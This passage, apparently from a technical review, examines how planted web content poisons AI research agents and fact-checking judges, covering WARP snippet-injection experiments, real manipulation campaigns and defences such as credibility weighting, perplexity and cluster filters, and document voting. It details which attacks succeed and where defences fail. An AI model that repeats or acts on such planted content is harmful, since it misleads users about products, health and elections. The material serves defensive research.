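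$$\rho_A(u; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}[u \in R_A(q)]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions in the cluster and $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages that agent $A$ retrieves for question $q$. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that video had a recurrence of 1. User-generated content, text that members of the public can post or edit, made up 17% to 23% of the pages the three systems retrieved, and most of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, each system retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions.

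A page with high recurrence reaches many questions, but the agent may still ignore what the attacker adds to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded three outcomes separately. Exposure means that the agent received the altered page. Citation means that the final report cited it, and mention means that the report named the thing the attacker wanted to promote. No report mentioned it without exposure, so

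$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

The researchers used software between the agent and the search engine to add the promotional text only when a real search returned the target page, so the live web was unchanged. In the main test, they chose one frequently retrieved page for each system and cluster and added about 13 words to its search snippet, which is typically about 25 words long. In another test, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, targeting up to three pages per cluster.

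| Added text | System | Exposure (%) | Citation (%) | Mention (%) | Mention if exposed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words, one snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| 13 words, one snippet | STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| 13 words, one snippet | OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| 130 words, full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| 130 words, full threads | STORM | 75.6 | 41.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 |
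| 130 words, full threads | OmniThink | 61.7 | 46.7 | 18.3 | 29.7 |

When one snippet was altered for Co-STORM, 60.6% of runs were exposed to it and 50.6% of those runs produced a mention, so the mention rate across all runs was 30.7%. The 38–51% range that the paper's abstract calls a citation rate is the mention rate among exposed runs only. Across all runs, mention rates were 22–37%.

When the attack failed, it was usually because the agent didn't retrieve the page, or retrieved it but left the promoted name out of its report. Targeting three snippets instead of one raised exposure to between 66% and 88%, and overall mentions to between 33% and 46%. Burying the text in a long thread weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The added words were at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet exposed agents mentioned the promoted name in 30% to 53% of their reports.

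Some topics were much harder to attack than others. Once exposed to planted content, the three systems recommended or mentioned a fictional roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Each figure comes from a small number of runs. The researchers suspect the model was more sceptical about an unknown cryptocurrency.

### How much of this would survive on the live web?

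The snippet test favours the attacker because it assumes that a new comment will appear in the search snippet. A snippet shows only some of a page's words, and may leave out a new comment at the bottom of a thread. The test with full threads avoids this assumption, but it applies only to a judge that opens the page, and VeriScore, for example, does not.

The researchers also didn't test whether moderators would remove the text before a search engine indexed it. If, hypothetically, half of such comments survived long enough to be indexed, Co-STORM's 30.7% mention rate would fall to about 15%. An attacker could offset some of this loss by reposting. Survival also depends heavily on the site and the subject. Zhang and colleagues point to a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade.

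They did not attack any commercial system either, because that would have meant publishing false content where real users could find it. They looked only at which sources two commercial agents cited when nobody had tampered with the results. User-generated content made up 12.1% of citations for Gemini Deep Research but 3 of 748 citations for OpenAI Deep Research. These figures are a minimum, since an agent may read pages it doesn't cite. Even so, the difference suggests that a judge's exposure to WARP depends greatly on how its search works.

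The model in the experiments, GPT-4o-mini, is also old by now. Newer models may resist planted pages better, though such pages still often misled the newer models that Bi and colleagues tested.

### Fake supplements

Two of the 11 clusters contained questions about the best supplements for building muscle and losing weight, and WARP almost never reached the agents on these questions. Few user-generated pages appeared repeatedly in these searches, perhaps because health authorities and other established sites filled the results. This might suggest that health questions are fairly safe.

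A second experiment had less reassuring results. After moderators of a supplement community on Reddit reported real attempts at manipulation, Zhang and colleagues tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities. They kept only questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence. The planted snippet was written as if by a user who had found the compound disappointing and switched to another one, which did not exist.

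Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%), cited it for 97 (21.1%) and named the fake compound in 46 reports (10.0%). The questions covered many different compounds, so Co-STORM received the text much less often than in most of the original clusters. When it did receive the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test.

Zhang and colleagues describe these mentions as recommendations, but their example is closer to hearsay than to advice. According to the report in that example, some dissatisfied users switched to the fake compound and had better results. A judge checking whether the compound works could still count that sentence as support. The new herbal extract in the running example is more like these obscure compounds than like the popular supplements in the original clusters.

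### The cost of blocking user-generated content

The simplest defence against WARP is to drop pages from sites where the public can write. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the system did not search for replacements. A language model grading the reports from 1 to 5 gave them an average of 4.26, compared with 4.30 without the block. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

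The researchers say in the abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but the loss they measured is very small. They argue that their measures miss much of the loss, since the grades mainly reflect how well the model writes and the diversity measure barely captures first-hand experience. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that the loss is larger than measured.

Nobody here measured whether blocking sites makes a judge's verdicts more accurate, which is the important question for a judge. The effect may depend on the claim. Ignoring Reddit does little harm when a judge checks the date of a clinical trial, but an outcome judge looking for side effects could miss a lot of evidence, because patients may describe liver trouble on a forum long before a journal or regulator does. Blocking Wikipedia would remove the entire knowledge source of a judge like FActScore.

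A fixed blocklist also leaves gaps. Sohu and CSDN, two of the most effective platforms in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, were not among the eight blocked sites. Filtering out unusual text doesn't close these gaps. The planted snippets in WARP were slightly more fluent than genuine posts, so such a filter would have tended to remove the genuine posts first.

### Cases outside the laboratory

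In early 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested a data void by publishing an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first, citing a championship that did not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, but Claude did not. By contrast, no tool cited the 40 WordPress posts. Germain's site may already have been established in search engines, and there were no serious rival pages on the subject.

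Others have used similar methods for fraud. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reports on Dark Sourcery, a campaign that Israeli experts described in September 2026. The attackers got fake phone numbers, email addresses and links into AI systems' answers. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reach a company's customer service may end up talking to a scammer.

Political campaigns have tried planting documents on a larger scale, but their reach is disputed. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* recounts how NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, exposed a Russian propaganda network called Pravda. NewsGuard's March 2025 audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about 33% of the time. An earlier NewsGuard audit, which Lawfare describes, found a similar rate of 31.75% for Storm-1516, a different Russian operation that ran fake local news sites such as the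 "Boston Times".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result from a small audit. Only 5% of the chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. These references appeared mostly where reliable outlets had written little, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in coverage rather than successful manipulation.

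The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard asks about falsehoods it already knows are circulating, and some of its prompts are deliberately leading. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user meets Pravda's claims. They are more relevant to a judge, which may have to check such a falsehood. A judge can still be vulnerable if data voids explain the results, because an attacker can look for a gap in coverage or create one by using a new name.

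Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports on another such campaign, in which a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states targeted AI crawlers and chatbots before the midterm elections. Sites that look like newspapers are a sensible choice because the models in the Schuster study favored even invented newspapers over individuals.

### What platforms and search companies have done

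According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, companies had been posting disguised promotions for peptides and hormone treatments so that chatbots would pick them up. They posted in *r/biohackers*, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, whose volunteer moderators responded by banning new standalone posts on both subjects. Members can now discuss them only in weekly collective threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026).

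Search companies have done less that outsiders can check. Since 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited one form of parasite SEO, in which a site hosts outside content to exploit its own good ranking. But the policies exempt ordinary forums and comment sections, where WARP would place its text. Google has also given some of this material more prominence. Its AI Mode labels some Reddit and social media posts as "Expert Advice", according to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026).

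Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten AI search tools. Six of them, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future product work. The researchers suggested limiting how much any one site contributes to an answer, giving less weight to very recent user posts, and watching for many similar posts appearing at once. They did not test these measures, and each has a drawback. A real product recall, for example, would also produce many new and similar posts within a few hours.

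## Does giving more weight to credible sources help?

A judge that can't keep planted pages out of its search results may still limit their influence by giving more weight to credible sources, for instance by weighting a drug regulator more heavily than an unknown shop. Probability theory gives an exact rule for setting these weights. The rule works well only if the judge also knows which sources are independent of each other.

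### How much each source should count

Suppose a claim is either true or false, and a source with reliability $r$ gives the right answer with probability $r$, whichever answer is right. Support from this source is then $r/(1-r)$ times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the judge should multiply the odds of the claim by that ratio when the source supports it, and divide by it when the source contradicts it. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the logarithms of these ratios simply add up:

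$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} + \sum_{i\ \text{for}} \log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i} - \sum_{j\ \text{against}} \log\frac{r_j}{1-r_j}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability of the claim before the judge reads anything, and $P$ is the probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, a source rated 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and a source rated 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. A source rated 0.5 has a weight of 0, because it is right only half the time.

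For example, the judge might start at 50% on the claim that the herbal extract does not harm the liver. A regulator and a hospital, both rated 0.9, report liver damage. Together they contribute 4.39 against the claim. The manufacturer then plants pages that call the extract safe.

| Planted pages | Weight for the claim | Weight against | Probability that the extract is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on sites rated 0.6, treated as independent | 4.05 | 4.39 | 42% |
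| Eleven on sites rated 0.6, treated as independent | 4.46 | 4.39 | 52% |
| Four on a host rated 0.8, treated as independent | 5.55 | 4.39 | 76% |
| Eleven on sites rated 0.6, counted as one origin | 0.41 | 4.39 | 2% |
| Four on a host rated 0.8, counted as one origin | 1.39 | 4.39 | 5% |

Even though the ratings are sensible, the judge gets the wrong answer whenever it counts enough copies as independent sources. Dependence between sources therefore matters as much as their ratings.

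The judge doesn't have to prove that the eleven pages share an origin. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10% chance that they do. The pages then multiply the odds of the claim by

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6^{11}}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.4^{11}} \approx 1.58$$

A single page would multiply the odds by 1.5, and eleven independent pages would multiply them by 86. A 10% chance of copying removes nearly all the extra weight, because eleven mediocre sources would hardly ever all agree on their own. The same chance of copying between the regulator and the hospital only reduces their combined ratio from 81 to 43, since two good sources agree most of the time anyway. The calculation assumes that the search would also have returned any pages that disagreed.

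### Ratings by people and by language models

The rule needs a value of $r$ for every source, and the obvious place to get one is an organisation that rates news outlets, such as NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read both images and text judge news brands, used Media Bias/Fact Check as its reference. It warns that the ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Ratings of news outlets are also little help in judging a supplement shop or a patients' forum. They can go out of date too, since a manufacturer could buy a respectable old website and keep its good rating until somebody reviews it again.

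A language model can rate any site immediately and at almost no cost, but it is often unclear what the rating is based on. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) found links between models' credibility ratings and particular features of language. If wording affects the rating, someone who plants a page can choose wording that raises it.

Models also interpret a source's credentials inconsistently. According to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), they often attach different prestige to "K years old" and "established in year Y", although the two phrases carry the same information. Many models recognise a well-known source under several of its names, but some fail when a name looks very different from the usual one. The study warns that this leaves room for deceptive identities. *Brand-as-Memory* describes the related threat of someone attaching a trusted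 brand to a text to make it seem credible.

### Ratings from a track record

A source's past accuracy is harder to fake than a name. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to measure it across the web without checking every fact by hand. The system, built at Google, extracted simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality. It then alternated between judging each fact by a weighted vote of the sites that stated it and judging each site by the average probability of its facts. By default, every site started with an accuracy of 0.8, and the system repeated the two steps until the estimates settled.

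The weight of a site with accuracy $A$ in this vote is

$$\log\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no claim $n = 1$, which gives the rule above. When there are many possible wrong answers, agreement counts for more, because independent sources would seldom make the same mistake. Planted pages make the same mistake on purpose. If a judge asks for the highest safe dose and there are ten possible wrong answers, each source rated 0.9 has a weight of 4.50 and each planted page rated 0.6 has a weight of 2.71. Four planted pages now beat the regulator and the hospital, where the yes-or-no claim required eleven.

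Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. They inspected 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and found 85 of them trustworthy. A site's track record often differed from its popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's standing. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

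Using known facts to set the starting accuracies helps. Doing so with Freebase, a large database of facts, reduced the mean squared error of the system's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054.

An attacker could exploit this method by publishing many trivial facts. Twelve of the 100 inspected sites had too few non-trivial facts, such as a site about Hindi films that mostly states that the films are in Hindi. The manufacturer could publish 99 true statements about capsule sizes and opening hours along with one false statement about the liver. Its site would have an accuracy of 0.99 and a weight of 4.60 on a yes-or-no claim, enough for a single page to outvote the regulator and the hospital. Dong and colleagues suggest giving trivial facts less weight. They also note that some sites copy from others, and that nobody had yet made copy detection work for billions of sources.

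Accuracy can be a misleading measure of credibility even when nobody cheats. If 90% of the products in a market are safe, a shop that calls every product safe is right 90% of the time. The rule therefore gives it a weight of 2.20, but its praise contains no information because it would have said the same about a harmful product. A judge would need to know how often each source calls safe products safe and how often it calls harmful ones safe. Dong and colleagues used a pair of rates like this for their extraction software, but gave each website only one accuracy score.

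*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to language models. Its system, RA-RAG, puts the same questions to each source separately. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the weighted majority, leaving out the questions it can't answer. To answer a new question, RA-RAG consults only the few most reliable sources with relevant information, four in the main experiments.

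This design gives some protection against flooding. Eleven pages on one site produce only one answer. Eleven separate sites rated 0.6 could take just two of the four places, next to the regulator and the hospital, and would lose the vote. Limiting the number of sources also lowers accuracy only slightly. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting four gave 76.8% correct answers, while consulting all of them gave 78.0% but required more than a hundred times as many calls to the model.

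Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| An account on X that posts breaking news | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These estimates are good, but they are for politicians' claims, which news reports discuss at length. The researchers acknowledge that specialised topics have far fewer references to check against, and a new herbal extract is such a topic.

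*CrEst* (2025) takes a shortcut and rates each document by its agreement with the others retrieved for the same question. According to the paper, this can fail when most of the retrieved documents are unreliable, as they are in a PoisonedRAG attack. Agreement over hundreds of questions is much harder to fake, but an attacker who wants to change one verdict can answer all the other questions honestly.

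### Getting the ratings into the model

Once a judge has credibility ratings, its language model still has to use them. Models already favour some kinds of source without being told to, but Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse this preference. Developers have therefore tried giving models the ratings explicitly.

The simplest way to give credible sources more weight is to label each document with its credibility. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, used the labels high, medium and low, and found that models not trained to use them followed them erratically. In one test, a news quiz where three-quarters of the documents were fake and labeled "low", the labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

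The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples whose answers explained how the labels related to the question. They call the result credibility-aware generation. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 31.5% on the quiz with labels alone and 61.3% after this training. The training labels reflected only a document's relevance, so the model seems to have learned to follow labels in general. In the quiz, however, the labels always correctly identified the fake articles.

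CrAM, by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, needs no fine-tuning. It changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word draws on the words before it. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. CrAM first uses 100 sample questions to find the heads that contribute most to wrong answers when a false document is present. In those heads, it multiplies the attention to each document by the document's rating:

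$$(A_h)_k^{*} = \mathrm{Norm}\big((A_h)_k \odot \bar{s}\big)$$

Here $(A_h)_k$ is the attention that head $h$ gives from word $k$ to every other word, $\bar{s}$ contains the ratings, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ makes the result add up to 1 again. CrAM rescales the ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so if three good documents are rated 8, 9 and 10, the adjusted heads give no weight to the one rated 8. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can't use it on a model that a company offers only through an interface.

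Two studies tested such methods on Llama3-8B with one false document among the true ones. Deng and colleagues used Natural Questions. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used HotpotQA and added a new method that splits documents into short statements and rates each one. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first with perfect ratings and then with ratings from a language model.

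| Method | Natural Questions, perfect | Natural Questions, model-made | HotpotQA, perfect | HotpotQA, model-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 16.0 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Ratings in the prompt | 29.9 | 24.2 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Removing low-rated documents | 33.1 | 26.6 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| CrAM | 36.9 | 30.7 | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG, two versions | – | – | 53.4 and 55.1 | 40.3 and 32.3 |

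With perfect ratings, removal leaves only the true documents, so those two entries in the table are the models' scores without any false documents. CrAM scores slightly higher, which seems suspicious. Deng and colleagues suspect that some false documents revealed the right answer by denying it, for instance by saying that the first Nobel laureate in physics was Einstein, not Röntgen.

Every method helped a great deal, even with model-generated credibility ratings. But on HotpotQA, switching from perfect to model-generated ratings lowered scores by 10 to 23 points, more than the difference between the best and worst methods. CrAM scored lower than simply removing low-rated documents. A developer would therefore gain more from better ratings than from a better method of using them.

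Credibility-aware generation did very badly in the same retest, scoring 5.8% on HotpotQA even with perfect ratings. This is mostly because the model writes long explanations and the test accepted only exact answers.

A more serious limitation is that the model-made ratings in both studies measure whether the text seems right to a language model and provide little information about who wrote it. Hwang and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of retrieval, which is to supply knowledge the model lacks. A model that has no information about the extract can only guess whether a report of liver damage is credible.

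### Tests of source ratings in 2026

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, weighted documents by source type before the model read any. They multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a fixed number for its source type, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Their collection held 120 health documents, ten of them planted.

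Giving more weight to credible sources raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. However, planted documents still took 14 of the 50 places across ten queries, down from 16. Results improved for four queries. They got worse for two because the new ranking also pushed down harmless documents with low ratings. This was a favourable test, since every planted document was correctly labelled as a low-rated source type. Planted documents with false labels were harder to suppress. The experiment is tiny, but it gives little reason to expect much from source types alone.

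Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, approached the problem from the side of disagreement. Their method compares each claim in an answer with each document separately and records whether the document supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant. For a claim with $D^+$ supporting and $D^-$ contradicting documents, the degree of conflict is

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

The researchers had models answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with ten documents from Google. They then told the models about the conflicts and asked for a new answer. This raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. Having the model also assess how trustworthy each document was raised it only to 85.19%, about one more correct answer for every 600 questions.

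That small gain doesn't settle whether source ratings work, because nobody had planted anything in these search results and the ratings were the model's own. Weighting documents equally would matter more under attack. With the regulator and the hospital against eleven planted pages, the degree of conflict is 2/13, or 15%, which looks like a minor dispute. It would be 50% if each document counted by its log-odds weight, and 92% if the eleven pages also counted as one origin.

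### Objections to weighting by source

Weighting can make the judge discount people who are right but unknown, such as patients whose forum posts may be the first sign of liver damage. If the judge rates such a post at 0.55, the post has a weight of 0.20, and 22 independent patients would be needed to match the regulator and the hospital together.

This is a good argument against discarding low-rated documents. Pan and colleagues found that their trained model, which received such documents along with credibility labels, did better than models that never saw the documents. Small weights at least allow genuine reports to add up. A competitor could still invent 22 patients, so a judge would do better to treat a cluster of such posts as a reason to search for hospital data than as conclusive evidence.

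Established sources can also be wrong together. If the regulator and the hospital both relied on the same flawed study, their combined weight should be 2.20, not 4.39. In one of the TruthfulQA examples, feedback about conflicts made a model's answer worse. The model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it. The remedy is to test highly rated sources for independence in the same way as suspicious ones, by checking what evidence each had.

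Trusted sites carry text by people nobody has vetted, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A Reddit comment or a Wikipedia edit benefits from the whole site's reputation. Rating each page or author separately would help, but a new page has no track record. Dong and colleagues merged pages that had fewer than five extracted facts with other pages from the same site, so a newly planted page could inherit the site's good score. RA-RAG can treat each social media account as its own source, but a hacked account keeps its old rating until the next update.

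A judge could instead count each host only once per claim. The four planted pages on the host rated 0.8 would then contribute 1.39 instead of 5.55, and the manufacturer would have to get its text onto four separate trusted hosts to win. But fifty patients who independently report liver trouble on the same forum would also count as only one report.

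## What do filters and voting across documents add?

When a judge assesses a claim about a new herbal extract, it may have no useful rating of any page it finds. Some defences, such as filters and voting, don't need ratings. Filters remove documents that look planted, and voting limits how much any single document can change the verdict. If a bad verdict gets through, tracing can show which piece of text caused it.

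### Filtering by wording

A perplexity filter removes texts that a language model finds improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The filter relies on the attacker leaving garbled text, for example by swapping words to make a document rank higher in retrieval. PoisonedRAG left no such trace, because a language model wrote its false passages. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of clean and planted texts overlap considerably, although the designers of blocker documents had reported a clear difference. The filter would also tend to discard honest but clumsy documents, such as a patient's misspelt forum post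 or a badly translated safety notice. According to *SilentRetrieval* (2026), lightweight filters like this one were not enough on their own against its attack, and combining them with defences at the answering stage worked best.

### Filtering by similarity

TrustRAG's first stage is a cluster filter. Like the filter that prevented about two-fifths of Fact2Fiction's flipped verdicts, it relies on planted texts resembling each other. Before deleting a tight group, it checks how much wording the documents share, to avoid deleting honest documents along with a single planted one.

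The filter's design therefore lets a lone planted document through. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the filter alone cut the attack success rate from 93% to 2% when two in five texts were planted, but only from 73% to 50% when one in five was planted. The CorruptRAG and AuthChain attacks need only one planted document per question.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten documents instead of five, remove near-duplicates, and cluster the rest. They then delete the most suspicious group of three or more. The suspicion score of a group $C$ is

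$$S = r \cdot \log(|C| + 1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r$ is the group's similarity to the query, $|C|$ is the number of documents in it, $\sigma$ is their average distance from the group's centre, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Against PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question, the average attack success rate across six models was between 0.8% and 16.2%, depending on the dataset and the attacker's knowledge. The filter wrongly removed 1% to 10% of the honest documents.

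That loss is small, but benchmark questions rarely involve breaking news. Suppose a regulator warns that the extract damages the liver, and eight newspapers report the warning in their own words. Their articles match the claim closely, resemble each other and form a large group. The score penalises this pattern, so an outcome judge with this filter could delete its best evidence.

An attacker can also avoid forming a cluster. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) call TrustRAG's assumption unrealistic because attackers would naturally make their texts resemble honest ones. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) mixed texts from three attack methods and found that many planted texts were fairly close to clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on planted texts that varied in style and logic, and the complete system held the attack success rate to 9% or less.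 But the complete system also has a second stage, which may account for much of that result.

### Filtering by what the model already knows

In TrustRAG's second stage, the model writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares this with the remaining documents, discards whatever conflicts or looks irrelevant, and answers from the source it rates as more reliable. On Natural Questions, when one text in five was planted, this stage cut the attack success rate from 50% to 9%.

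The method assumes that the model already knows the subject. In these tests it often did, since Llama answered 70% of the questions without any documents. When all five texts were planted, the complete system still answered 83% correctly, and most of those answers presumably came from memory.

However, if a judge's model learned in training that herbal supplements are mostly harmless, this filter would push it to discard the first report of liver damage. The problem is worse for an outcome judge, because the events it looks up may have happened after its training ended.

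### One document, one vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a voting method that doesn't try to recognise planted text. It has the model answer from each document (or small group of documents) separately and then combines the answers, so a planted document can't change how the model interprets the others.

Free-text answers are hard to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest." One version of RobustRAG therefore counts each keyword at most once per document and writes the final answer from the frequent ones. A judge chooses from a few fixed labels, so it can use a plain majority vote.

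Suppose the judge reads ten documents about the claim that the extract eases knee pain. Seven support the claim, two contradict it and one says nothing useful. The attacker does the most damage by replacing supporting documents with contradicting ones, because each replacement takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. After two replacements the vote is 5 to 4, and the claim still passes. After three it is 4 to 5, and the claim fails. In general, if the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the winner survives $t$ replacements when

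$$a - t > b + t, \quad \text{that is,} \quad t < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Here $(7-2)/2 = 2.5$, so two planted documents can't change the verdict, whatever they contain. Three can, but they won't always. If they replace the two dissenting documents and the abstaining one, the verdict still wins 7 to 3.

Xiang and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to calculate certified accuracy, the share of questions the system is sure to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. Their test closest to a judge's task used multiple-choice news questions with ten documents. On this test, Llama 2 scored 79% without a defence and 78% with voting, and its certified accuracy against one planted document was 69%. Certified accuracy for free-text answers was much lower, at 26% to 38%.

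### Where the guarantee ends

The inequality gives no protection once planted documents make up half the votes, and it usually fails well before that. Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of zero when five of the ten documents are planted. PoisonedRAG's planted documents filled nearly every place in the search results, so they would win a majority vote.

Zhou and colleagues measured the decline on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then the attack success rate at different shares of planted documents, all in per cent.

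| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | 20% planted | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| RobustRAG (keyword voting) | 61 | 27 | 46 | 63 | 75 | 83 |
| TrustRAG, cluster filter only | 65 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| TrustRAG, complete | 82 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Voting works best against a few planted texts, while cluster filters work best against many, so a judge could reasonably use both.

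Many honest documents also don't vote. In three sets of questions that Shen and colleagues ran through Google, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the true answer. With ten documents, that is two or three useful votes. If three documents support a claim and seven abstain, the verdict survives the replacement of one supporter (2 to 1) but not of two (1 to 2). Protection against two replacements would require a margin of five votes, which a judge would hardly ever get for an obscure extract.

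Voting also fails when the evidence is spread over several documents. One page might say that the extract contains a certain compound, and another that this compound damages the liver. Neither page alone contradicts the claim that the extract is safe, so a judge reading each page separately would abstain both times. This may be why RobustRAG did badly on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions. With no attack, three models each scored 54% with RobustRAG, compared with 71% to 82% without RobustRAG. Reading documents in groups of three can help, but then one planted page spoils its whole group's vote. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each, which would fit a judge that already works with sub-questions.

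### Keeping the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each document separately, and removes documents that give it no answer. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

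If the contradiction checks were perfect and the honest documents all agreed, this method would remove every planted document as long as planted documents were in the minority. Shen and colleagues also simulated imperfect checks, which wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs as contradictory and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and planted documents. Planted documents rarely got into the chosen set until they made up more than about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty.

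The next table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers replaced the first or last of ten documents with false evidence.

| Model and defence | RealtimeQA, no attack | Planted first | Planted last | Natural Questions, no attack | Planted first | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 64 | 43 | 17 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 56 | 53 | 55 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
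| Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60.0 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 77 | 45 | 55 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

ReliabilityRAG barely lowers accuracy when there is no attack, and sometimes raises it. RobustRAG lowers it by 6 to 10 points, mostly because it reduces the documents to keywords.

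Using rank as a sign of reliability is harder to defend. Shen and colleagues argue for it because search companies have fought manipulation for decades. But in their experiments, another model re-ordered Google's results by how well they matched the question. A planted page can match a question perfectly, and its high rank then helps the attacker. In a version for 50 documents that samples them by rank, a page with planted instructions ended up in the final set for 61.4% of questions when ranked first, 12.3% when ranked 25th and 0.8% when ranked last.

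### What these methods cost

Cluster filters take little computation. GuardRAG needs no extra calls to the language model, and TrustRAG takes about twice as long as a system without a defence. Voting takes more computation because the model reads every document separately. For the adviser's four claims, with ten documents each, that means 40 short readings instead of four long ones.

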